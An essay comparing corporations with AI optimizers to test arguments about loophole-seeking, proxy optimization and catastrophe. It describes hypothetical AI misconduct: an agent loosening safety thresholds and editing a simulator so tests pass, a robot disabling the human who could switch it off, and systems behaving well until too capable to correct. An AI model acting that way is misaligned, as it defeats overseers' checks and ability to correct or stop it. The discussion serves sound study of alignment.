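# Corporations and human institutions as a test of AI loophole-seeking arguments

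## What edge instantiation claims, and why firms are a test of it

Edge instantiation is a problem that some researchers expect in artificial intelligence (AI). They think that if a powerful system is told to score as highly as possible on some measure, the top-scoring solution will usually be an extreme one that the instruction allows but that is nothing like what the people who gave it had in mind. A related idea, the nearest unblocked strategy, is that if those people add a rule against that solution, the system will move to the closest one still permitted, which may be just as bad. Both ideas are used to argue that sufficiently capable AI could cause a catastrophe nobody wanted.

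The argument is mostly about machines that could outmanoeuvre their overseers, so much of the debate relies on analogy, and corporations and public agencies are the obvious one. They are powerful, they are bound by many rules, and they pursue objectives (profit, a waiting-time target, an exam pass rate) that only roughly match what the public wants from them. People have drawn conflicting lessons from this. Some see the corporation as a runaway optimizer that already exists. Others note that centuries of profit-seeking have not ended the world, and others think firms are too limited to be informative about AI either way.

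An optimizer is anything, such as a program, a firm or an agency, that searches among possible actions for those that score best on some objective. The objective is whatever selection, pay or training pushes the optimizer to increase in practice. A proxy is an objective that serves as a measurable stand-in for what people want, as test scores do for learning.

### Smiling faces and cauldrons

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and one of the earliest writers on AI risk, described the idea in *Edge instantiation*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital. Suppose designers want an outcome X and write a scoring function F on which X seems likely to score well. The solution that maximizes F may still lie at an extreme edge of the space of solutions, and be a very unnatural version of X or not X at all.

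Yudkowsky's first example responds to Bill Hibbard, who had suggested giving AIs the goal of making people smile and training them on pictures of smiling faces. Yudkowsky answered that a powerful enough system would fill the reachable universe with molecular smiley faces. It would need no malice to do this. If the score counts smiles, and smaller smiles use less material, then making the smallest faces gives the highest count. The ambiguity of "smile" is only part of the problem, because someone picking at random from everything that counts as a smile would sometimes pick a normal one, while a search for the maximum goes to an extreme case every time.

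Hibbard replied, in a passage Yudkowsky reproduces in *Magical Categories*, that a machine that powerful would recognize human expressions better than people do and would certainly not be fooled by molecular pictures. This objection has some force against the particular example but less against the general pattern, because a system can recognize that its designers would reject a solution and still have no reason to avoid it, unless their rejection lowers the score.

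The other example is based on the Sorcerer's Apprentice. An agent told to fill a cauldron floods the workplace because its score rises with the amount of water. The designers forbid it to move more than 50 kilograms of material, so it stays under the limit by building helpers, which flood the workplace instead. The designers then set the score to 1 for four buckets or more and 0 for anything less. The agent builds extra helpers anyway, because it calculates that having them refill the cauldron repeatedly, in case something goes wrong, would raise its chance of success from 99.9% to 99.99%.

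A last fix is to have the agent satisfice, or stop at the first plan that is good enough instead of looking for the best. But flooding the room is also good enough, and a single internal step that ranks plans by some score, perhaps a routine that saves disk space, can be enough to make the agent choose it. Yudkowsky concludes that the problem resists patches, though he does not call it unsolvable. Arbital also describes it as much less severe for agents that are not advanced, which matters a good deal when applying the argument to firms.

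### What happens after the rule

The 50-kilogram limit is a small example of the nearest unblocked strategy. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* gives a longer one, about an AI with the goal of human happiness. At first the AI tells jokes and helps landladies take out the garbage. With more computing power, it comes up with giving people heroin, and the programmers add a penalty for that. It then turns to cocaine, to inventing a drug that is on nobody's list, to building a separate machine to do the injecting, to paying humans to do it, and to an advertising campaign for voluntary use. Each penalty works until the AI's range of options widens again. Once the programmers have covered all of these, the AI goes back to helping with the garbage, and everything looks fine until it becomes too capable for them to edit and notices that it could alter brains directly.

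Yudkowsky gives three preconditions for expecting this. First, the system must choose actions for their consequences, or at least run a search in which whatever favoured the blocked action also favours similar ones. Second, the domain must be too rich for anyone to list all those similar actions. A programmer who forbids the centre square in tic-tac-toe can check that no other square does quite the same job, but nobody can list every chemical that works like heroin. Third, the designers must have failed to specify exactly what they value. Chess is also rich, but a chess program has an exact definition of a win, so nobody has to keep patching its goal.

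A regulated firm fits these conditions fairly well. Managers choose products and processes for profit, technology and contract law allow more variations than any regulator can list, and no statute covers everything the public cares about. Yudkowsky writes that when lawmakers ban a lucrative practice and the people affected expect no penalty for keeping to the letter of the law, the usual result is a similar practice that barely escapes the ban. He takes this as a sign that the theory applies to at least some human economic actors, though he calls people who obey the law "poor analogies for mathematical algorithms". He names no cases, so his original statement of the theory uses institutions as an illustration rather than as evidence.

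Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, doubted that the preconditions will hold for AI. He commented beneath the entry that a design of the form "maximize this, minus a penalty for that" looks doomed for many reasons, so sensible developers will build something else. Yudkowsky suspected that they really disagreed about whether any part of an advanced system will maximize something over a rich space of options, a question that also applies to firms.

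### Why the neglected variables suffer

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a standard AI textbook, described the mechanism more generally in an online discussion on the website Edge. The discussion opened with *The Myth Of AI*, a talk in which Jaron Lanier (2014) dismissed most fear of AI as mythology, but said of the big technology companies that "the distinction between a corporation and an algorithm is fading". Russell took the fear more seriously, writing that "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want." When a system optimizes over *n* variables but its objective mentions only *k* of them, the other *n* − *k* will often end up at extreme values, and the result may be very bad for people who care about one of those variables.

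Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) proved a version of this in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, a robot's objective includes only some of the attributes of the world that a person values. Resources are limited, so more of one attribute leaves less room for the rest. Suppose the robot has settled on a state in which some omitted attribute is above its lowest possible level. The robot could raise its score by lowering that attribute slightly and using the freed resources to increase an attribute that its objective includes. It can therefore settle only on a state in which every omitted attribute is at its lowest possible level.

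The proof depends on trade-offs. If leaving a variable alone doesn't make the objective any worse, optimization creates no pressure to change it. The model also draws explicitly on economics, where a *principal* hires an *agent* whose interests differ and no contract covers every eventuality, so applying the result to firms requires little extrapolation.

When an optimizer drives a neglected good to its minimum, the损 damage depends on how much value there was at the start. *Against Proxy Optimization*, by Sven Neth, gives an example with two goods, happiness *x* and beauty *y*, where the true value of a state is *x* + *y*. Limited resources require 2^*x* + 2^*y* ≤ 20, and neither quantity can fall below zero. Maximizing happiness alone reduces beauty to zero and brings happiness, and therefore total value, to about 4.25. That is a serious loss if the world began at (3, 3), worth 6, but a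 slight improvement if it began at (2, 2), worth 4. The optimizer pushes equally hard in both cases and eliminates beauty in both.

Neth concludes that fully optimizing a proxy makes things worse than they are today if the proxy neglects a feature that matters so much now that no gain elsewhere could make up for losing it entirely. Clean water and public safety seem to fit that description. However, the result concerns the long run and does not establish how quickly the harm arrives.

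Russell's "often" needs another qualification, because the claim is much less obvious for modest targets, as Stuart Armstrong pointed out in *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*. An AI built to make as many widgets as possible has a use for taking over the world, while one built to make exactly 15 can apparently get by with an efficient factory. But Armstrong also showed that a modest target can leave another reason for extreme behaviour, at least for a system that really does maximize its expected score. If the score is −(*v* − 15)², where *v* is the number of widgets, its expected value equals −var(*v*) − (E[*v*] − 15)². The factory takes care of the second term by making 15 widgets on average. The AI can still raise its expected score by removing every source of random variation, and in an uncertain world that could mean acquiring spare capacity, control over suppliers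 and, at the limit, control over anyone who might interfere.

### A firm with two kinds of waste

Suppose a firm sells 100 units at a margin of 10 each. Making each unit emits one unit of waste A, which would cost 3 to clean up and does 5 worth of damage to people downstream. That damage is an externality, a cost that falls on people outside the transaction and does not enter the firm's objective.

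With no regulation, the firm cleans nothing and earns 1,000. This illustrates Russell's point. Money spent on cleaning reduces profit, and the objective includes only profit, so the firm spends nothing on cleaning. The government then bans the emission of waste A. The firm can earn 700 by cleaning up, or 900 by paying 1 per unit to switch to a process that emits a different, unregulated waste B, so it switches. If B is as harmful as A, the accounts look like this.

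| What the firm does | Extra cost per unit | Profit | Damage to others | Profit minus damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emits waste A | 0 | 1,000 | 500 | 500 |
| Cleans up waste A | 3 | 700 | 0 | 700 |
| Switches to waste B | 1 | 900 | 500 | 400 |

The ban was meant to move the outcome from the first row to the second, but it produced the third. That is worse than no ban, because the firm has spent 100 on getting round the rule and the river is no cleaner.

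All this assumes that the firm knows about process B. Suppose it must first pay to find that process. Switching beats cleaning by 200, so if the search costs more than 200, the firm will clean up instead. An inspector who finds a clean factory might well conclude that the owners care about the river, or that the law has worked. But the firm's objective hasn't changed, so if a consultant later offers the design for process B at 50, the firm will buy it and earn 850.

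Arbital's *Context disaster* describes the same trap for AI testing: a system that picks from a narrow set of options can look well behaved, and the same criterion applied to a wider set can pick something awful. (The entry also covers systems that behave well on purpose until nobody can stop them. The firm in the example is not doing that. It just has not found the loophole.)

The threshold also depends on scale. The switch saves 2 per unit, so a firm that sells 10,000 units would pay up to 20,000 to find it. Larger size and cheaper search both make evasion more likely, even if nobody's motives change.

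The example is more hopeful than the AI story because the firm can run out of cheap substitutes. Suppose the government also bans B, and the next substitute costs 2 per unit. The firm adopts it and earns 800. Once the government has banned that too, and the cheapest remaining substitute costs 3 or more, using a substitute no longer beats cleaning and the patches have worked. In Yudkowsky's version, the cheap substitutes never run out, because a system that grows more capable keeps finding new ones. One can look up which version is closer to the truth for actual industries.

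### Three claims that tend to travel together

People who argue about corporations and AI often conflate three claims. The loophole claim is that optimizers exploit gaps between their objective or rules and what people intended. The extremity claim is that they exploit these gaps as far as they can, not just as far as is convenient. The catastrophe claim is that if an optimizer is capable enough, the result is irreversible harm on the scale of humanity. Someone can accept the loophole claim and reject the other two, as many economists presumably would.

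The firm with two wastes illustrates only the loophole claim. To illustrate extremity, it would also have to consider every other way to raise its profit, such as lobbying against the ban, bribing the inspector or moving the plant abroad, and choose the most profitable. Even then, it would emit 100 units of waste, because it has 100 units to sell.

Evidence on the loophole claim is the easiest to find. It includes what firms did in the years after a rule blocked something profitable, and what schools, hospitals and police forces did once their funding or reputation depended on a metric. The main risk is selection bias, since companies that quietly comply don't make the news. Evidence on the extremity claim is harder to get because it concerns things that did not happen, such as managers making savings they knew about or raising prices when they could have. If firms routinely pass up easy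 profits, that is evidence against the extremity claim as a description of firms, but not against the loophole claim.

The catastrophe claim fits awkwardly with known examples of reward hacking (an AI scoring well by some unintended route). In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) note that most of these examples are benign and that designers can usually repair the objective afterwards. They worry about extraordinarily competent systems, because under the conditions of their model only highly capable optimizers are dangerous. They imagine an electricity company that rewards a coding agent for reducing outages and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, triggered when sensor readings cross a safety threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds. Then it edits the simulator so that the tests still pass. An agent acting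 at random in the same job would get almost no changes accepted.

If that is right, the fact that no corporation has destroyed the world is only weak evidence against the catastrophe claim, because the theory predicts the same for any optimizer no more capable than a corporation. Nor is it evidence for the claim. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) shows that a disastrous proxy can exist even when an AI's values agree with human values almost everywhere. The construction takes the human value function and adds a thin spike of high score at the very worst state of the world. They acknowledge that this proves such a proxy can exist but does not establish how likely one is, so the mathematics alone does not settle the matter. Institutions offer some evidence about likelihood, most of it indirect, in the worst harms they have done, whether anyone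 could undo those harms, and what stopped the institutions from going further.

### Two readings of a well-behaved firm

Most firms, most of the time, do not poison rivers, and there are two quite different ways to read that.

One explanation for the tameness of corporations is that they have a real drive to extremes, but regulation, in the broad sense that includes courts, rivals, staff and reputation, holds it back. Firms constantly push against these limits. On this reading, the people who built the limits deserve the credit for that tameness, and the worry about AI is that it might be the first optimizer able to escape such limits.

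The other reading is that optimization in practice stays bounded. Search takes effort and managers have limited attention, so firms never search far enough to find the monstrous solution. Marklund and colleagues have a similar formal result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. In their model, a proxy that carries only a little information about what people want leads to disaster when a sufficiently capable agent maximizes it, but under mild optimization some such proxy does better than no optimization at all. Firms may operate in that middle range. Whether a more capable AI would too depends on what keeps firms there.

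As the search example shows, a factory may be clean because a constraint holds the firm back or because the firm isn't pushing very hard. These explanations predict different behaviour once the constraint is removed, whether a legislature repeals the rule, inspectors stop coming, or somebody makes the search easy. If the constraint was holding the firm back, its behaviour should move toward the extreme fairly soon afterwards and keep moving. If the firm was never pushing very hard, most of its behaviour should carry on much as before.

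## The view that corporations already behave as runaway optimizers

Some writers think companies already are runaway optimizers, so we can see how one behaves without waiting for a powerful machine. The idea is older than most of the debate about AI risk. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, wrote in *The Human Use of Human Beings* of "machines of flesh and blood", his term for the bureaus, laboratories, armies and corporations that use people as cogs. The computer scientist Danny Hillis, in *The First Machine Intelligences*, credits Wiener with recognizing that the first artificial intelligences had already begun to emerge.

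The comparison later caught on among people who worried about AI. *The UFAI among us*, an early post on the discussion forum LessWrong, claimed that its readers probably already belonged to an unfriendly AI (UFAI) with human components. Benjamin Kuipers, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, wrote an academic version in 2012. In December 2017 two science fiction writers, Ted Chiang and Charles Stross, brought the idea to a wider public within two weeks of each other. Stross called corporations "very old, very slow AIs" in a keynote at a hackers' congress in Leipzig, and Boing Boing (2017) shared the talk before the end of the year. The political theorist David Runciman later wrote a book on the idea, *The Handover* (2023), which treats both states and companies as artificial agents.

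### The case for it

These writers differ in emphasis, but their arguments share four premises: a corporation acts as one agent, its objective omits much that people value, it outlasts and outperforms individuals, and it helps shape the rules meant to bind it.

*An Existing, Ecologically-Successful Genus of Collectively Intelligent Artificial Creatures* (Kuipers, 2012) started from the definition in the textbook Russell co-wrote, where an agent is anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through actuators. A corporation stores knowledge in databases, memos and the heads of its staff. It reasons through business processes, in which colleagues check one person's proposal against the company's goals before anyone acts on it. Kuipers also pointed out that Apple fired its founder, Steve Jobs, in 1985, which would have been impossible if Jobs and Apple were the same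 agent.

The LessWrong post gives the example of Joe, an Apple employee who wants money for himself. If employees simply imposed their own values on the company, Apple would try to enrich Joe, but it tries to enrich Apple. Some commenters thought "Apple" here just meant its shareholders. One noted that some people see high executive pay as evidence that insiders do redirect companies toward enriching themselves.

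The textbook definition is easy to meet, since *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) applies the same concept to thermostats. Jobs's dismissal shows that no single person controlled Apple, but it doesn't show that Apple consistently pursued one goal, because a divided committee can also fire its chairman.

In *Emergences*, Hillis (2019) gave a better reason to expect companies to behave as single agents, at least in future. Employees used to be able to ignore a policy that seemed senseless or unkind. Hillis argued that this is getting harder because companies build their policies into software, and staff often can't solve a customer's problem even if they want to. Kuipers imagined the end point of automation as a company, perhaps in finance, with no human workers or even shareholders.

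*Dude, you broke the future!* (Stross, 2018), the published text of a talk, gives the fullest treatment of the premise about objectives. Stross argued that companies have different overt goals, such as making cars or beer, but all need revenue, which he compared to breathing. He linked this to instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with different final goals tend to seek the same means. He likened companies to the paperclip maximizer, a hypothetical AI that turns everything it can reach into paperclips because that is its only goal. Elon Musk fears such a machine, but Stross thought several of Musk's own companies fit the description. He called Tesla a "battery maximizer" and said that SpaceX maximizes payloads in orbit. In his view, both exist to maximize returns to investors, even if that ruins the planet the investors live on.

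Chiang (2017) argued in *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* that corporations lack "insight", the ability to step back and ask whether the current course of action is a good idea. The people in charge presumably have insight and could notice when things are going wrong, but capitalism doesn't reward them for using it. Kuipers argued that society uses shame and guilt to restrain people who behave badly within the law, and that a corporation as such feels neither.

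Stross himself weakened the comparison with the hypothetical paperclip maximizer, which has only one agenda, by adding that existing corporations have several at once: the overt goal, profit, expansion, and whatever the current boss wants.

The claim that corporations outlast people is doubtful. Kuipers called them potentially immortal and noted that compound interest becomes very powerful only after several decades. But Stross reported that the typical lifespan of a company in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, fell from 60 years in the 1950s to less than 20 today, so most of these companies' employees will outlive them. The claim is more plausible for the whole population of companies, because competition keeps replacing dead firms with others that also need to accumulate wealth. Corporations are also said to outperform individuals. Hillis wrote that organizations can know more,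 sense more and make more complex plans than any one person, but critics answer that they are superhuman only at some kinds of task.

The last premise, about rules, matters most for the comparison with AI. In the example of the two wastes, the firm accepted the ban and looked for a way around it. A large company can also try to change the ban. Kuipers noted that companies choose headquarters where the laws suit them, and that the US Supreme Court's 2010 *Citizens United* decision lets them spend freely to influence voters. Hillis said that they can track the details of bills in Congress as no individual can. Robert Axelrod, a political scientist who took part in the discussion of Hillis's talk, thought that a company's influence over rules depended on its size. A small restaurant wants to survive and make money for its owners, while a huge chain can also try to control how the government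 regulates restaurants.

Stross described two ways regulators fail. They can be captured by the industry they oversee, because an agency that regulates a complex industry has to hire people who understand it, and most of those people come from that industry. They can also act too late. The European Union's requirement that websites warn visitors about cookies would have been useful in the mid-1990s, he said, but it arrived in 2011, when companies could already track people without cookies.

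Hillis went further and argued that individuals cannot control such organizations. He cited Ashby's law of requisite variety, a principle from cybernetics, which he took to mean that a controller needs at least as many states as the thing it controls. His conclusion seems hasty, because an off switch with two states can shut down a computer with billions. Controlling every detail of a company may require something as complicated as the company, but fining it or dissolving it does not.

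### The fossil fuel industry as a machine

The best-known version of the comparison is a remark by Russell, which John Thornhill quoted in a Financial Times column that the NZ Herald reprinted. Russell suggested thinking of the fossil fuel industry as an AI system that people gave the "fixed objective of maximising its profit", and said "it has won". He said the industry has human components but functions as a machine, and that it has "outwitted the rest of the human race".

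This illustrates his own point about neglected variables well, since the climate does not appear in an oil company's accounts. Thornhill's column draws the parallel with carbon taxes, which economists propose to add the missing cost to the calculation.

The industry works less well as an example of a single optimizer, because it consists of many companies, some of them state-owned. They share an interest in weak climate policy, so they may lobby together while remaining rivals in most other respects. Stross had the same difficulty with cars. He said the car industry alone isn't a pure paperclip maximizer, but together with oil, road-building and insurance it starts to resemble one. He held this "ecosystem" responsible for about 1.25 million road deaths a year, as a side effect of the drive to sell cars. If he is right, serious harm does not require one agent with one plan. But the argument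 about edge instantiation concerned a single search for the highest-scoring plan, so these examples support it only indirectly.

"Outwitted" also covers two different things. Much of the industry's success comes from selling people fuel they wanted to buy, and emissions rise with sales. That supports the loophole claim, because the industry's objective leaves out the harm from emissions. It gives little support to the extremity claim, because nobody had to search for an extreme plan to cause that harm. Political efforts to block climate policy are closer to what Russell needs, since there the industry would be acting on the people trying to restrain it.

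### Whether a company must maximize profit

Russell assumes that somebody gave companies the objective of maximizing profit. People often say the law did, usually citing *Dodge v. Ford*, a 1919 case in which the Michigan Supreme Court declared that a business corporation exists primarily for the profit of its stockholders. The court said directors may choose how to pursue that purpose but may not change it. Kuipers cites a 2010 Delaware case in which eBay, a Craigslist shareholder, sued Craigslist's directors for trying to protect the company's culture at the expense of shareholder value. The court ruled against the directors, holding that anyone who chooses a for-profit form takes on a duty to promote the company's value for its stockholders.

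Lynn Stout, a corporate law scholar, argued in 2007 that law schools should stop teaching *Dodge v. Ford*. Kuipers lists her among the authorities who hold that directors may act in the interests of employees, customers, creditors, the community and the environment as well as shareholders. Directors can often justify this as good for shareholders in the long run. Under the business judgment rule, courts presume that directors acted in the company's best interests, and anyone who challenges them has to prove otherwise.

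The duty to shareholders is strictest when a company is for sale. In *Unocal* (1985), the Delaware Supreme Court said that a board resisting a takeover must show that the bid threatened the company and that its response was reasonable, but it allowed the board to consider the effects on employees and the community. A year later, in *Revlon*, it held that once a sale is inevitable, the board must get shareholders the highest price.

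Stout's critics, who include Leo Strine, a former chief justice of Delaware, reply that directors may look after other groups only as a means to shareholders' welfare. Kuipers took a middle position, concluding that a company may legally pursue values other than profit if it can justify them by their long-term value to shareholders. For instance, a firm with a lot of coastal property could defend spending heavily on climate change.

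The disagreement may matter less than it seems to for predicting what companies do. A director who wants to clean up a river can usually cite some long-term benefit to the company, and a court will seldom question it. So the law permits a good deal of restraint in pursuing profit, whichever side reads the cases better. Companies might not use that freedom, though, and Kuipers thought that many decide strictly on profit.

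Stross's argument doesn't rely on a duty to put profit above all other considerations. He agreed with the writer Cory Doctorow that this supposed duty is a "lie", and argued that the pressure comes from competition, because a company that makes no money goes bust or is taken over by a bigger one. But competition only removes companies that earn too little to survive. It doesn't force the rest to take the most profitable action every time, and it is weakest where companies have few rivals. Chiang worried most about Google, Facebook and Amazon because they dominated their markets, which means they were under the least competitive pressure. Investors and bonus schemes may supply some of the missing pressure.

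The source of the objective matters more for Russell. According to the World Socialist Movement's *Stuart Russell's 2021 Reith Lectures on 'Living with Artificial Intelligence'*, he told his audience that blaming corporations is silly because "we're the ones who wrote the rules". A legislature could amend the law if a statute created the profit motive, but rewriting directors' duties will change less if the motive comes from competition. If large companies help to write the rules, as the fourth premise holds, Russell's "we" includes them.

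Hillis (2015), in *I Think, Therefore AI*, defended the comparison between corporations and AI but doubted that companies maximize anything very well. "No intelligent CEO", he wrote, believes that his or her corporation efficiently optimizes the benefit of its shareholders. His comparison is compatible with this doubt because it requires only that organizations have goals of their own, which need not be profit.

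### Opposite lessons from the same comparison

Russell treats corporations as a warning about AI. In *If We Succeed* he wrote that a highly competent machine is enough to cause catastrophe if people cannot specify their preferences completely and correctly. On this view, a company that damages the climate is an early and relatively weak case of what a more competent machine would do. He proposes building AI systems that are uncertain about what people want and therefore keep checking with them.

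Ted Chiang drew nearly the reverse conclusion. He began with Musk's example of an AI that is told to pick strawberries and ends up covering the Earth in strawberry fields. Chiang wrote that most people find this absurd, but technologists find it plausible because they are used to their own companies behaving that way. In his words, they have "unconsciously created a devil in their own image". He later told the journalist Ezra Klein that most fears about AI "are best understood as fears about capitalism". Stross called Musk's alarm "mirror-blind". Kuipers considered the risk of a robot takeover very small. He feared subjugation by corporations, and wrote that humans no more face extinction than chickens or dairy cows do.

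The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander replied to Chiang in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018). He pointed out that fusion power plants would resemble stars in how they work, but nobody concludes that stars are the real fusion plants and that humans will therefore never build one. This seems right. If corporations do harm because their objectives leave things out, that makes it more likely, if anything, that a machine with an incomplete objective would do harm too.

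Chiang may still be right about why the idea appeals to billionaires, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's proof about omitted goods does not depend on that appeal. Chiang thought the fears were probably genuine. He rejected the idea that technology companies were spreading them as a deliberate distraction, because Mark Zuckerberg, who would have had the most to gain, was fairly complacent about AI.

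His explanation of corporate behaviour also weakens his argument about insight. He held that managers are capable of insight but that the system does not reward them for acting on it. A superintelligent AI could likewise realize, as he wrote that it ought to, that covering the planet in strawberries is in nobody's interest, and still not be rewarded for acting on that insight. Hibbard's defence of his smile-seeking AI had the same problem.

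The dismissal depends on a forecast that human-like or superintelligent AI is not coming soon. Stross said in 2017 that he saw little evidence of self-directed, human-like AI arriving any time soon, and Chiang told Perrigo, in a profile for Time, that hearing people discuss superintelligence as something that will actually happen was "just jarring". If such machines were centuries away, it would make sense to worry about companies first, even for someone who accepted every step of Russell's argument. But the forecast has become harder to defend, and without it, another of Stross's claims supports Russell's position: he said that existing safeguards would work even worse against true AIs, which would change too fast for the law to keep up.

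Hillis belonged to both camps. He wanted people to work out how to control corporations before designing rules for hypothetical machines, partly because he expected that to be easier. He also called designing machines that will design still smarter machines "the most important design problem in all of time", and expected these machines to resemble existing organizations, "only more so".

Others accept the comparison and find it fairly reassuring. Edge's *I, For One, Welcome Our Superintelligent Machine Overlords* describes corporations as sociopaths that have done great damage but have also been a great force for good. After Hillis's talk, the psychologist Alison Gopnik said she found it convincing that corporations and nation states became agents of this kind with industrialization, an argument she attributed to Runciman. But she noted that people became healthier on average over the same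 period. Hillis answered that everything depends on the balance of power between people and organizations, and that technology may be shifting that balance.

By 2026 it seemed less natural to choose between fearing AI and fearing companies, because companies were racing to build the most powerful AI. At a summit in New Delhi that February, Russell said that governments were letting private entities "essentially play Russian roulette with every human being on earth" (Fortune, 2026). On that view, the profit motive would help cause an AI catastrophe, and regulating these companies is a way to prevent one.

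### The charge of changing the subject

Yudkowsky objected to the comparison mainly because of how people use it. Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences* calls the claim that "corporations are the real danger" derailing, unless the speaker has already argued that superintelligent machines are harmless or sufficiently improbable. It equally dismisses the comforting argument that superintelligences are no more dangerous than corporations because the world has seen similar entities before.

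By that standard, Stross and Chiang are not simply derailing, because both argued, though only briefly, that superintelligence was improbable. Stross called the belief in a coming technological singularity "a warmed-over Christian heresy", and Chiang observed that the methods behind a champion Go program would not help a robot to scramble eggs. Neither remark is much reason to set aside a risk of extinction. The charge of derailing doesn't apply to Russell, who uses companies to draw attention to AI.

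In the comments on *The UFAI among us*, Yudkowsky also objected that millions of people were already engaged in the struggle over corporate power, while hardly anyone worked on the catastrophic risk from AI. That objection is weaker now that AI risk is the subject of international summits. It also depends on the two causes competing for the same people, which is doubtful because regulating AI companies can serve both.

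He was also amused that people "of a certain political bent" described corporations, but not governments or religions, as unfriendly AIs. One commenter replied that companies, unlike governments and religions, have legal personality. Another suspected that people who talk this way trust governments too much.

The complaint does not apply to several of the most careful writers. Wiener included armies and bureaus. Kuipers counted governments, unions and churches in the same "genus" as companies, and Hillis wrote that religious orders, political parties and charities also drift from their founding principles. The complaint applies better to Chiang, who wrote that people expect governments to supply the oversight that corporations cannot supply for themselves, but did not ask whether the overseeing agencies have any more insight than the companies.

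## The view that the record of corporations counts against catastrophe

Companies have pursued imperfect objectives for centuries, and many people are glad they exist. Katja Grace, who leads the research group AI Impacts, thinks this shows a gap in the standard argument that AI will cause a catastrophe. Yann LeCun, a deep learning pioneer and former chief AI scientist at Meta, goes further. He thinks societies already know how to correct powerful agents with the wrong objectives, and that machines will be easier to correct than companies.

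### The same argument about a different subject

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, began by laying out the argument she wanted to test. ("X-risk" is short for existential risk, the risk of human extinction or something comparably bad.) It has three steps:

1. Superhuman AI systems will probably have goals. Systems with goals are useful, and training may produce them even when nobody intends it. A system with inconsistent goals also has some reason to make them more consistent.
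2. Those goals will probably be about as bad for people as an empty universe. Almost any goal gives a system a reason to seek control, and nobody knows how to specify a safe one or install it reliably. It is easy, though, to choose a goal that is useful for a while and deadly later.
3. Systems with bad goals would take control from humans, either quickly, by inventing something destructive, or slowly, by accumulating power and resources.

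Grace then replaced "AI system" with "corporation" and went through the argument again. She admits that a couple of parts don't carry over, such as the remarks about machine learning. The rest fits surprisingly well. Goals are as useful to a company as to a machine. Her example of a goal that works for a while and then becomes deadly was already "maximize company revenue". A large company also has far more resources than any individual.

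Yet few people think that corporations will wipe out humanity. Philosophers say that an argument like this "proves too much" because its premises look true but lead to a conclusion that hardly anyone accepts. Something in the argument must be wrong, but this objection does not identify which part. A premise could be false of corporations and true of AI, or false of both. The argument could also depend on an unstated premise, perhaps that the agent can defeat everyone who would try to stop it. Anyone who expects AI to become that powerful can add this premise and keep the conclusion about AI.

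Grace suggests that companies may be harmless because "they are made of humans so can be somewhat reined in", or because they lack the intelligence or coherence to do worse. But in that case, she writes, "the original argument needs to make reference to these things". This demand is fair and rather modest, since it leaves room for a repaired argument. Grace concluded that existential risk from AI is a reasonable concern, though she could not see why anyone would think it overwhelmingly likely.

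Companies are easier to substitute for AI systems in her version of the argument because she defines a superhuman system as one somewhat more capable than the most capable human. A big company meets that standard at many tasks. An argument that started from systems more capable than everyone else put together would not apply to companies, because no company comes close to that.

### Agents that only half pursue their goals

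Grace writes most about coherence, earlier in the essay. A perfect maximizer would judge every possible plan by one standard and always take the best, which requires more computation than any physical system can do. She therefore calls every real agent a *pseudo-agent*, one that pushes toward a goal without seizing every chance to advance it. Pseudo-agents range from a thermostat to a system that keeps the room at 68 degrees by upgrading the house, buying research, influencing the culture and building a mining empire.

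Corporations are somewhere in between, and Grace thinks buyers may want AI systems to stay there too. A system that pursues its goal by unexpected means is hard to use when its owner cannot state exactly what they want. She notes that employers often prefer staff who predictably follow rules to staff who try to make the company succeed in unforeseen ways. She imagines AI systems that act like somebody trying to make Walmart profitable, who plans and makes forecasts but doesn't invent nanotechnology to manipulate everybody's brains. She concedes that the market would probably favour systems that are more single-minded than is good for society, since some of the harm falls on people other than the buyers.

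Even a system that cares only about its goal might find conquest a poor way to reach it. Grace says that taking over the universe would, all else equal, help her find romance, but it is so hard and expensive that the idea is laughable. She also imagines AI systems that maximize Amazon's market share "within broad legality". They sell people incredible amounts of stuff, but killing everyone never looks like the best plan.

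Erik Jenner and Johannes Treutlein, two alignment researchers who responded to Grace's essay, think this reassurance holds only for easy goals. If humanity has failed to achieve something, any system that reliably achieves it must use a method people have missed, and many such methods involve gathering resources or manipulating people. They also expect competition to make goals harder. An AI that places advertisements well might win an election without doing anything alarming, but if the other party has a similar AI, winning will take more than that.

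Walmart has competitors, so the same competitive pressure should apply to Grace's example. But real retailers have faced it for decades, and it has mostly produced low prices and loyalty cards. Either competition pushes retailers toward extremes less than Jenner and Treutlein expect, or retailers would have gone further if they had known how, and Grace's substitution cannot show which is true.

### LeCun and the coffee robot

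LeCun made his claim in a Facebook argument, which *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* (2019) reproduces. He had posted an article in which he and the neuroscientist Tony Zador argued that people overestimate the danger of an accidental AI takeover because they confuse intelligence with a drive to dominate.

Stuart Russell answered with the example of a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. A human along the way might switch it off, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. If the human would intervene with probability *p*, the robot succeeds with probability 1 − *p* if it ignores the button, and always succeeds if it presses it. Pressing the button is therefore the best policy for any *p* above zero, even though nobody gave the robot hatred or a survival instinct.

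Zador objected that killing humans is risky because other humans will retaliate. Russell complained, correctly, that this changes the problem, but the new problem is closer to a company's situation. Suppose that if a robot pressed the button, retaliation would stop it with probability *q*. The robot now does better by pressing only if *q* is smaller than *p*. A company that attacked its regulators would face courts and police with far more force than it has, so *q* is high for companies. Their long record of leaving regulators alone is therefore weak evidence about how an agent with a low *q* would behave.

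LeCun also thought one would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a superintelligent machine an open-ended objective with no safeguards, and rather incompetent not to keep some way of adding new terms to the objective when the machine misbehaved. He compared worrying about this to worrying about cars without brakes. If the safeguards failed anyway, he thought a second machine that specialized in neutralizing the first would win.

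He argued that people have been correcting objectives for millennia. Parents teach children how to behave, and laws deter theft by penalizing it. He wrote that societies even do this to "super-human and super-intelligent entities, such as corporations and governments". In his view, machines should be easier to correct, because education and law can only influence a person or company from outside, while engineers could edit a machine's objective directly (if they can locate it).

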